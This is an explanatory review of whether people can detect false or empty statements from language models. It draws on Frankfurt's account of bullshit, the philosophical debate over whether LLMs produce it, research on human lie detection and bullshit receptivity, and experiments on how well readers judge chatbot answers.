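# Can people tell when a language model is bullshitting, and does experience with human deceit help?

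## What counts as bullshit, and how detection is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. To write each word, a model assigns a probability to every word that might come next and adds one of the likelier ones to the text. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I knocked my pencil off of my", where a model might assign 50% to "desk", 10% to "table" and practically nothing to "legislate". The same procedure produces both true and false sentences, and they are equally fluent.

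Someone reading such an answer has to decide whether to believe it. Most people have made similar decisions all their lives, about salesmen who exaggerate and colleagues who bluff, and they may expect this practice to help with language models. Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, remarked that most people are rather confident that they can recognise bullshit and will not fall for it, and he thought this was one reason why hardly anyone had studied it. He offered no data for the remark. Testing whether the confidence is justified, for human speakers or for machines, requires a definition of bullshit and a way to score people's attempts to detect it.

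### The liar and the bullshitter

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's attitude to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth, because he chooses his words to make his audience believe something other than what he believes. Frankfurt, quoted in Prospect, says the liar and the honest speaker are "playing on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game." The bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, without being guided by the facts either way. He hides that the truth-values of his statements "are of no central interest to him", as Frankfurt writes in a passage reprinted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

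Bullshit, in the sense Frankfurt's essay describes, is speech or text that someone offers as informative without regard to whether it is true. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises a blessed country and its divinely guided founders. The orator does not care what his listeners believe about American history. He wants them to think he is a patriot with deep feelings. In another example, Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She had just had an operation. Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt takes his complaint to be that she had not even tried to get it right.

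Bullshit can therefore be true. Landes imagines being bored in front of Monet's haystack paintings and remarking, to sound clever, that the village in the background depicts stasis and change at once. His companion looks at the village and finds that the remark is right. It is still bullshit, because Landes had no reason to think it true and did not care whether it was.

Landes uses a second case to show why the distinction matters to a listener. Suppose a friend wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. When he claims three hours, a listener who knows the habit learns that he slept for more than three. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and picked the number because it sounded low, the listener learns nothing from it. Presumably much of what people learn from dealing with liars is how to work out what a speaker wants and correct for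 it. A bullshitter also has a motive, but it has no fixed relation to the facts, so knowing it doesn't tell the listener how to correct the claim.

Frankfurt's account also suggests that bullshit is hard to detect from the text alone. He points out that whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind, and he says the same of humbug, a close relative of bullshit. Two people can therefore say the same sentence when only one of them is bullshitting. Careful wording is not a sign of good faith either, since Frankfurt names advertising, public relations and politics as fields where skilled craftsmen work tirelessly to get every word of their bullshit right.

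### Do language models bullshit?

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that language models produce bullshit. They objected to the word "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false statements. Landes shares their complaint that the word suggests a normally sound process has gone wrong, when the model produces its true and false statements in exactly the same way. According to the abstract that Language Log reprints, Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguish hard bullshit, whose producer intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from soft bullshit, whose producer has no such intention. They say models produce at least soft bullshit, and possibly hard bullshit if a program can be said to have intentions.

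Fisher (2024) objects that indifference sounds like a state of mind, which a model may not have. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that they mean only the absence of any concern for truth, and Fisher grants them that reading for the sake of argument. She also argues that a thing without intentions does not say anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" and pebbles on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither counts as a speaker, so neither can bullshit.

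Fisher therefore drops mental states from the definition. A model engages in what she calls mindless bullshitting when it answers a factual question with a statement it has not assessed for truth or falsity. This includes unconstrained word prediction, but not cases where the model looks its answer up in an outside source or passes a calculation to separate mathematical software and reports the result. She concludes that models can bullshit but do not always do so. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described him losing his footing at the water's edge during a garden party in the summer of 1992 and smiling good-naturedly. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher gives this improvement little weight,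 and she reports in a footnote that other users could still obtain false accounts.

Fisher's test is whether a check took place, and she says explicitly that the check need not be a good one. By this test, a model that consults a bad source and repeats its error is not bullshitting. This may be the right way to define bullshit, but it doesn't help the person who reads the error.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object to Hicks, Humphries and Slater on different grounds. *Output first*, Wyatt's talk on the dispute, gives their three reasons for defining bullshit by the quality of the text. First, developers train many models further to give correct answers, and these models do appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it, yet some of what they produce is still bullshit. Second, comparing a model to a careless human speaker treats it as something that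 could have cared. Third, if indifference makes text bullshit, then everything a model writes is bullshit, including text nobody would call that. Of Wyatt's two examples, a list of five invented journal articles and a report identifying real flaws in a draft paper's argument, only the list seems to be bullshit.

Wyatt's own definition does not refer to mental states. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition handles his two cases well, but it also has results that Frankfurt would have found odd. If a careful historian gives a wrong date after honest research, and the date was all the listener wanted, the historian has produced bullshit. Landes's remark about Monet is not bullshit under this definition, because it helped his companion to see the painting.

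Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher, and Gunkel and Coghlan, either miss the Glasgow argument or answer only part of it. He objects that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent, and that the rhetoric of bullshit harms education by making it harder to teach students to use the tools sensibly. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, published in Times Higher Education, he adds that Frankfurt's project was moral.

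Much of this depends on how far one can infer indifference from the way the program works. Landes holds that a model that only predicts words cannot care about the right answer. That seems right, but the truth can still influence which words it predicts. Fisher notes that the text from which a model learns contains "The capital of France is Paris" far more often than the same sentence with Berlin, so the most likely continuation will often be the true one. Unlike the friend who makes up a number of hours, a model therefore produces statements that carry information about the world, and a reader who dismissed them all as bullshit would reject much that is correct. But some of the statements carry little or no such information, and the prose does not show which ones.

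### What experiments count

Most experiments with machine text avoid the philosophical question of what counts as bullshit. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know, show people a model's answers, and record whether people believe them. This lets the researchers count confident falsehoods, which are false statements made with no sign of doubt.

Confident falsehood and bullshit overlap but are not the same. A lucky guess is bullshit by Frankfurt's standard, but in such an experiment it counts as a correct answer that people should believe. An honest error from a bad source counts against the model, although for Fisher it is not bullshitting. The larger omission is text that is empty or misleading without being false. Wyatt's list of features that make bullshit more likely includes vagueness, triviality, ambiguity and irrelevance to the question, and a true-or-false score measures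 none of these. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a visitor to Nice points at a line on a menu and asks what it is. The waiter calls it the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, and the dish turns out to be sardines in oil. The description had some connection with the dish, since an experienced diner could have guessed what it was from the name, but it still served the visitor badly.

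A few researchers have tried to measure the empty kind of bullshit directly. For *The BS-meter*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* and had ChatGPT write an article to match each title. They built a statistical model of the difference in language, then applied it to human writing. They report that it links ChatGPT's style to the kind of political speech George Orwell attacked and to the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs. They suspect that the later stages of chatbot development, including training a model to give answers people rate highly, make this style more prominent. The statistical model measures style, so a true sentence in the wrong style will score badly. Its training material also used only machine-written texts as examples of bullshit and only journal articles as the contrast, so a detector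 could do well on it by learning to recognise ChatGPT. The tests on human writing partly address that concern.

### False text and machine-written text

Whether a text is false and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A person can write a false product review, and a model can correctly summarize the boiling points of the noble gases. Someone who is good at judging one may not be good at judging the other.

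*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on whether people can tell if a machine wrote a text. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the sort found on dating, job and holiday-rental sites and judged which were written by real users and which by language models. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying them for accuracy did not help much (51.6%), nor did telling them after each judgement whether they had been right (51.2%).

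People shared some ideas about what to look for, but many were wrong. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, when texts with mistakes were more often human. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), a news article about the study, describes this as low accuracy with high agreement. But the participants' agreement was only 0.07 on the scale that Jakesch and colleagues used, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

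The 50 to 52% figure is irrelevant to whether people can spot a chatbot's errors, although it appears in discussions of that question. Nobody in these experiments judged whether a statement was true, and the language models dated from early 2023 or before. Most importantly, a person who asks a chatbot a question already knows who wrote the answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

### The measures

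The simplest score is accuracy, the share of judgements that are right. But accuracy mixes a judge's sensitivity with their general readiness to believe, and it is better to measure the two separately. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates true answers from false ones. Someone who flags three quarters of all answers as false, at random, will catch three quarters of the false ones but has no sensitivity, because they flag the true ones just as often.

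People usually make the opposite error because of truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the authorship study, told Stanford HAI that people are generally bad at detecting deception because they are "trust-default". A strong truth bias shows up in the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge takes to be right. This rate matters most to someone who may act on a wrong answer, but it can mislead on its own because a judge who rejects every answer has a rate of zero.

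To measure sensitivity separately from readiness to believe, researchers often ask people to rate how credible each answer is and then compute the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a reader rates three correct answers 9, 7 and 4 and two wrong answers 6 and 3, the correct answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs (all except 4 and 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A more trusting reader who rated every answer one point higher would have the same AUC.

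Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people are 90% confident, they are right about 90% of the time. A reader can be well calibrated without any sensitivity. If 95% of a model's answers are true, a reader who rates each one 95% likely to be true is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true answers from false ones. Conversely, a reader who rates every true answer 99% likely to be true and every false one 97% has perfect sensitivity, with an AUC of 1, but is badly overconfident about the false ones.

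### A worked example

None of these measures account for how common false answers are, which can matter as much in practice as the reader's skill. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and a reader might flag 60% of the false answers and 30% of the true ones.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags | 30 | 285 | 315 |
| Reader accepts | 20 | 665 | 685 |
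| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This reader has some ability to detect false answers, with an AUC of 0.65 if flagging counts as a low rating and accepting as a high one. But only 30 of the 315 flags (9.5%) are correct, because few of the answers are false. The reader flags false answers twice as readily as true ones, so a flag doubles the odds that an answer is false, from 1:19 to 2:19. Of the 685 answers the reader accepts, 20 are false, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.9%, but the reader also rejects 285 true answers. The false acceptance rate is 40%, since the reader accepts 20 of the 50 false answers.

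The reader is less accurate than someone who believes everything, judging 695 answers correctly compared with 950. When errors are this rare, it is sensible to believe most answers, so a high acceptance rate does not prove truth bias.

If the same reader takes part in an experiment where half of the 1,000 answers are false, he flags 450 answers, and two-thirds of those flags (300) are now correct. His accuracy is 65%, well above the 50% he would get by believing every answer. His AUC is unchanged. The results of such an experiment therefore do not show how much to trust a flag in daily use, unless we also know how often the model being used is wrong.

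How useful a flag is also depends on what the reader does with it. If he looks up each flagged answer, he finds one error in every ten or eleven searches, compared with one in twenty if he had picked answers at random. If he discards the flagged answers instead, he loses nine or ten true answers for each false one he avoids. That may be a fair trade for a question about a drug dose, but hardly for one about the cast of a film.

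## How well people catch lies and bullshit from other people

Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people detect lies, but they began studying how well people detect bullshit only recently. Most of the evidence on how well people could apply these skills to a language model is therefore about lies.

### Telling lies from truths

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers record short statements, some of them lies, and other volunteers try to identify the lies. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), statistically combined 206 published and unpublished reports covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges did not know the speakers, had no special training or equipment such as a polygraph, and had to decide on the spot. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, and a message lasted 52 seconds.

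The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, a false acceptance rate of about 52%. Bond and DePaulo also calculated an average d′ ("d prime") of 0.24. This measure of sensitivity is the number of standard deviations separating truths from lies in apparent honesty. If apparent honesty follows a bell curve of the same width for truths and for lies, a d′ of 0.24 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57.

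The results vary little from study to study. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but much of that spread came from small studies. One of the largest, with 10,304 judgements, found 54.3%. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2021) likewise reports that larger experiments converge on the average.

Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some skill at detecting lies, because the difference in how judges rate truths and lies is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That is a good reason to think the skill is real, but it hardly helps someone judge a single statement. In studies where half the messages were lies, a message that judges called a lie was a lie 56% of the time, and one they called true was true 54% of the time.

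### Why behaviour gives so little away

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, consider whether people catch lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off few useful ones. A 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues supports the second explanation. Most of the 158 cues it covered had no relation to lying, and the rest generally had a weak one. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, quotes the meta-analysis's conclusion that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint" and adds that nobody has since found a reliable nonverbal sign.

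According to Levine (2018), people everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact. *Strong, but Wrong* asked police officers and students to list signs of lying. Both groups mostly named gaze aversion, nervousness, movement and sweating, but research does not support these signs. In experiments, people also tend to suspect speakers who seem incompetent. Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and seeming deceptive, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

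Bond and DePaulo argue that people hold a double standard about lying. People see their own lies as minor and practical but other people's as shameful, so they imagine that liars are tormented by guilt. Few liars feel that way, and an honest person who badly wants to be believed may well look tense. In studies using silent video, judges believed speakers 54% of the time when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% of the time when they did.

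Relying on the wrong sign can be worse than guessing. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which observers tried to tell smugglers from non-smugglers. The observers said they had paid attention to nervous behaviour, but the smugglers came across as less nervous than the others. The observers were right 39.2% of the time, significantly below chance.

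### Professionals and training

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals who have practice with liars seem to be no better than laypeople at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference between the two groups in 19 studies where both judged the same messages. Across the whole literature, which included 2,842 professionals, the professionals were slightly more accurate (54.5% compared with 53.3%), but this advantage disappeared after a statistical adjustment for other differences between the studies. Professionals called 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for laypeople, so their experience seems to have made them more suspicious.

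One likely reason is lack of feedback, which the psychologist Paul Ekman includes among his explanations for why people fail to detect lies. An officer who believes a lie or suspects an honest witness may never learn of the mistake.

Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan still maintain that some professionals are very good at spotting the kinds of lies they know best. Their examples, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*, are police officers who readily spot lies about crimes and a minority of psychotherapists who spot lies about feelings. Bond and DePaulo disagree, partly because people can score high on short tests by luck. About one person in 18 would get at least eight of ten true-or-false judgements right by guessing. To remove this source of error, Bond and DePaulo devised a way to estimate how people would score on an infinitely long test.

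Whether training helps depends on what people learn to look for. The 2020 review finds no scientific support for the popular idea that fleeting facial expressions reveal lies, though companies sell courses in reading nonverbal cues. In another study described in *Unraveling the Misconception*, police officers watched clips of real interviews with suspects. Officers who named more of the cues from a well-known interrogation manual as signs of lying did worse at judging whether the suspects were lying.

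Methods that focus on what the speaker says have done better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) puts accuracy at around 70% for people who score statements with structured checklists, use special interviewing strategies or follow a simple rule about detail. Big Think's *You've been lied to about how to detect lies* describes such a rule, in which people judge a story only by how detailed it is and trust the more detailed ones. Loconte and colleagues note that even 70% is often considered too low for sensitive decisions. The rule about detail also works only while liars find detail hard to supply.

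### Why people believe by default

Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, argues that people usually aren't trying to detect lies. According to his truth-default theory (Levine, 2014), people in most conversations assume that what they hear is honest, and it doesn't occur to them that it might not be.

He argues that it is sensible to believe other people, partly because lies are rare. Most people are honest most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. People also tend to lie only when the truth would keep them from getting something they want, so in most conversations the speaker has no reason to lie. Communication would be very slow if listeners stopped to verify every sentence. Someone who believes other people therefore saves a great deal of effort and is usually right, but is sometimes fooled.

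Constant suspicion would make people less accurate when most statements are honest. If 95% of statements are honest, a judge with the average hit rates from Bond and DePaulo's studies would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who believes everything.

People stop believing a speaker by default when something makes them suspicious. They may notice a motive to lie, notice that a claim contradicts something they know, or hear a warning from a third party. The speaker's manner can also raise suspicion, though it is often misleading. Suspicion only makes listeners consider that the statement might be a lie, and they still need some way to find out.

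Suspicion alone does not reliably help people tell lies from truth. In a later commentary, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine explains that suspicion helps when the speaker is lying and hurts when the speaker is honest. Suspicion is also hard to induce. In Levine's first experiment, run with Steven McCornack, even participants in the high-suspicion condition judged most statements to be true. Levine writes on his website that he first attributed this tendency to believe to lazy thinking and later came to see it as adaptive.

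If Levine is right, the usual experiments overstate how often people catch lies, because asking "is this a lie?" prompts people to stop assuming honesty. He maintains that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies as they hear them. This is hard to test with the standard method, which requires asking people for a verdict.

Other researchers accept that people lean towards belief but explain it differently. Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account holds that people weigh whatever information they have. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street conclude that this account and truth-default theory make many of the same predictions about behaviour. *The Source of the Truth Bias* tested the idea that people believe because they have too little time to think, and three experiments found no link between the decline in truth bias and the time available. A fourth suggested that people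 believe a statement when it seems internally consistent. If so, a coherent false story would be easy to believe, however long the listener thought about it.

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suspect that people notice more than they report. Calling someone a liar is risky, they point out, because a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's reputation and proof usually takes time. They argue that indirect measures, which don't ask for an explicit verdict, may reveal an unconscious ability to detect lies. Levine rejects this and writes that "the human unconscious is a believer." Even if such an ability exists, it is of limited use to people whose explicit judgements don't reflect it.

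### How people find out about real lies

In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and describe how they had done it, rather than showing them recorded lies. According to Sánchez and Masip (2020) in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, the students had usually discovered the lie long after hearing it. They had learned of it from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they knew. Bond and DePaulo, citing the same study, say the discovery took days, weeks or even months.

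This suggests that people catch liars largely by finding things out, but they don't remember it that way when asked a general question. Sánchez and Masip gave 70 Spanish students two questionnaires. The first asked how they believed lies can be detected. All of them named some kind of behaviour, and fewer than one in five mentioned evidence, confessions or other outside information. The second asked how they had actually detected lies. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, 73% mentioned outside information.

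But 81% of those 26 also mentioned behaviour, and behaviour was still the more common answer in the study as a whole, contrary to what Park and colleagues had found. Behaviour may often arouse the first suspicion, which outside evidence then confirms. The students may also have remembered signs that fitted what they already believed about liars. Recall studies also leave out every lie that nobody discovered. A person who spotted half of all lies from behaviour but never learned about the rest would seem, from his memories, to be excellent at it.

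### Objections to the laboratory evidence

Critics have long complained that laboratory lies are too trivial to represent real ones. Most experiments do not meet all three of the National Communication Association's conditions for a realistic test: the researchers must know the truth, the speakers must choose for themselves whether to lie, and the speakers must care whether anyone believes them.

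People don't seem to detect lies much more accurately when the stakes are higher. Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates stay within a few points of 50% in studies of murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. In experiments that varied speakers' motivation, more motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect, but comparisons between studies did not confirm this. *Why Don't People Lie More* describes an experiment with 200 videos in which students either told the truth or lied about a news event. The researchers paid the speakers to be convincing and the judges to be accurate, but the judges still did little better than chance.

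A stronger objection is that the experiments take away the information people normally use. The judges do not know the speaker, cannot ask questions and have no time to check the claims. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) mentions an experiment in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews they watched concerned issues on their own campus. Skilled questioning can also raise accuracy by prompting answers that the questioner can check.

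Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, concludes that listeners should ignore how speakers come across and attend to what they say. He gives the example of an article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. He finds this figure implausible because it is about three standard deviations below the average in Bond and DePaulo's data, and few known mechanisms would push people so far below chance. A reader who didn't know this would have no reason to doubt the figure.

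The 54% figure describes how well people judge a stranger's statement with nothing else to go on. It probably underestimates how well they can do with knowledge and time, but this objection does not support the belief that experienced people can identify liars by their manner.

### Lies in writing

People who can't see or hear a speaker are only slightly worse off when judging whether the speaker is lying. Bond and DePaulo found that people who read a transcript were better at telling lies from truths than people who watched a silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who could hear the speaker. Loconte and colleagues cite a more recent study in which untrained readers of interview transcripts were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%.

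Researchers have proposed many signs of lying that could survive in writing. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars might write shorter sentences and use fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "except". They might leave out sights and sounds because they have no memory to describe, or avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie. Some of these signs depend on culture. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often, while those from collectivistic cultures used it more.

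Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that computer programs had succeeded at detecting written lies because of quirks in how researchers collected the texts. For instance, if honest hotel reviews came from real customers and dishonest ones from people hired to write them, a program might learn to tell the two sources apart instead of detecting lies. They collected new texts in German and English, asking participants to argue in favour of a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. In two of the three collections, participants reported their belief before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

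The usual cues had at most a negligible relation to deception in these texts. In older English collections, some cues were weakly related to deception, but which ones varied between collections. Some computer programs, including large language models, did well on the older texts but performed close to chance on the new ones. The language models tended to call nearly everything truthful, and in their explanations they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty.

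The study did not test human readers, so it does not prove that they would fail to tell sincere arguments from insincere ones. Its texts also lack one of the better clues to a lie, because someone arguing for a general claim does not have to invent events that a reader could check or find too sparse in detail. Still, if the wording of the two kinds of argument differs so little, it is hard to see what clues an attentive reader could use.

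The literature on lies, including these experiments, defines a lie as a statement the speaker does not believe, whether or not it is true. Someone who says that the Earth goes round the Sun but believes otherwise therefore counts as lying, while someone who makes an honest mistake counts as truthful. A person who relied only on detecting lies, and did so perfectly, would still accept every honest mistake.

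### Detecting bullshit

People are more forgiving of bullshit than of lies, as Frankfurt also thought. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes experiments by the psychologist John Petrocelli and colleagues in which people found it easier to completely reject a statement they knew was a lie than one they knew was bullshit. Bullshit may therefore influence people's beliefs even when they recognise it.

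The standard test of whether people recognise bullshit comes from *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015). Participants rate how profound they find sentences that have correct grammar and impressive words but no clear meaning. Later versions mix these with meaningful sentences. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect of Bullshit* (Dashnaw) gives "Imagination is inside exponential space-time events" as an example of nonsense and "A river cuts through rock, not because of its power but its persistence" as a meaningful sentence.

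Mixing the two kinds of statement lets researchers measure people's sensitivity to the difference separately from their general readiness to find things profound. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that detecting bullshit takes more than general scepticism and depends on noticing when an impressive claim is vague. They also think a readiness to accept statements as true may be an important part of the problem. They cite earlier experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which people with depleted mental resources mistakenly believed information that researchers had labelled false.

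The test covers only pseudo-profound bullshit. A reader can sometimes catch a pseudo-profound sentence by asking what it means, but that doesn't help with a made-up date or an invented journal article, whose meaning is clear.

### The bullshit blind spot

Frankfurt's remark that most people feel confident about recognising bullshit went untested for decades. Shane Littrell and Jonathan Fugelsang, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested it in two studies. Flemming reports in *Illuminating human bias and our ability to be misled* that participants from Canada and the United States evaluated 20 statements. They also estimated how well they had done and how they compared with other people.

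The participants who were worst at detecting bullshit overestimated their performance and thought they were better than average, while the best participants underestimated themselves on both counts. Littrell calls the overconfidence of the worst detectors a "bullshit blind spot" and the underconfidence of the best a "blindsight". In the second study, participants reported using both quick intuition and slower reflection. Littrell said in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the bullshit blind spot* (2023) that the worst detectors were overconfident whether they had judged the statements intuitively or reflectively.

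Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, reports newer research with the same pattern, and Dashnaw describes it in a Slovak sample of more than a thousand adults.

Part of this pattern may be a statistical effect. Suppose everyone guesses that they got 12 of 20 statements right. Those who got 8 right have overestimated themselves by four, and those who got 16 right have underestimated themselves by four. So poor detectors may not be especially bad at judging their own ability. But people's confidence would still be a poor guide to their skill, which casts doubt on the confidence Frankfurt described.

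### Can you bullshit a bullshitter?

Research on lying suggests that people who deceive often are also better at detecting deception, which gives some support to the proverb that you can't bullshit a bullshitter. But Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) note that producing bullshit often and falling for it are both associated with lower cognitive ability and less analytic thinking, so the same people might do both.

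The study described in PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* (2021) compared how often people bullshit with how receptive they are to several kinds of misleading information. It distinguished persuasive bullshitting, which is meant to impress or convince, from evasive bullshitting, which is meant to avoid a direct answer, for example when the truth might hurt someone's feelings. People who often engaged in persuasive bullshitting were more likely to fall for misleading information. Littrell explains in the article that this was not the case for evasive bullshitters, who tend to think more analytically and often have kinder motives.

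These are correlations, so they do not show that producing bullshit makes people more gullible. A habit of accepting impressive language without asking what it means could lead people both to talk that way and to believe others who do. But people who often used bullshit to persuade were easier to fool than others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if practice taught them to recognise it.

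## Judging a model's answer by reading it

Someone who asks a chatbot a question can often judge the answer only by reading it and the reasons given for it. That might be enough, because hesitant wording, a vague explanation or a gap in the reasoning could reveal that the answer is wrong, even to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Two hundred participants judged answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 gave to multiple-choice exam questions. The other 101 judged GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions.

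### What readers learn from an explanation

The researchers compared the readers' estimates with each model's internal confidence, a number the model computes but users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true". Internal confidence in this sense need not involve anything like a feeling of certainty.

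In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. Their judgments separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence did better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

The readers' result is close to the AUC of about 0.57 implied by Bond and DePaulo's figures on detecting strangers' lies. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people do slightly better than guessing on both.

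Readers also put too much trust in the answers to the exam questions. Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the confidence readers expressed and averages the gap across all answers. Suppose a reader gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 12 (60%) are right. The reader gives another 20 answers a 50% chance, and 10 are right. The gap is 30 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second, so the reader's calibration error is 0.15. The participants' error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models' internal confidence.

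Readers had a more realistic idea of how often GPT-4o mini was right on the trivia questions than on the exam questions. Their calibration error on the trivia questions was only slightly larger than the model's (0.17 compared with 0.14). But they were just as poor at telling which answers were wrong, with an AUC no better than for the exam questions.

### Length and expressions of doubt

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that varied in confidence and length. The researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, with a long explanation, a short one or no reasons. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The replies without reasons had about nine.

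Readers trusted answers with long explanations, of about a hundred words, more than those with short ones, and trusted answers without reasons least. But the extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC for telling the two apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and a statistical test moderately favoured there being no difference between these conditions.

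Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's judgments. People gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began with "I am sure". The wording didn't help them judge the answers in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was likely to be right.

A model can easily write either a sure or an unsure explanation, as one of the exam questions shows. In the question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what they then have in common. When the prompt told it to be sure, it explained that the carts would move as one. When the prompt told it to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, even though they were stuck together. One of the short, unsure versions ended with a different answer.

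Steyvers and colleagues then asked whether readers would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" going with low confidence and "I am sure" with high. In these, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence in the answers was closer to how often the answers were correct.

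| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error of internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

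The improvement is probably real, but the table may overstate it. The researchers set the boundaries between low, medium and high internal confidence by choosing the ones that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the boundaries they tried was 0.65 rather than 0.69. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results (0.68 and 0.69).

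None of the participants in these experiments used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its internal confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on its expressions of doubt more than these participants could, or they might stop noticing them.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong

After judging each exam answer, participants answered the question themselves, using the model's response and their own knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Those who worked with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model, and those who worked with PaLM2 were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%.

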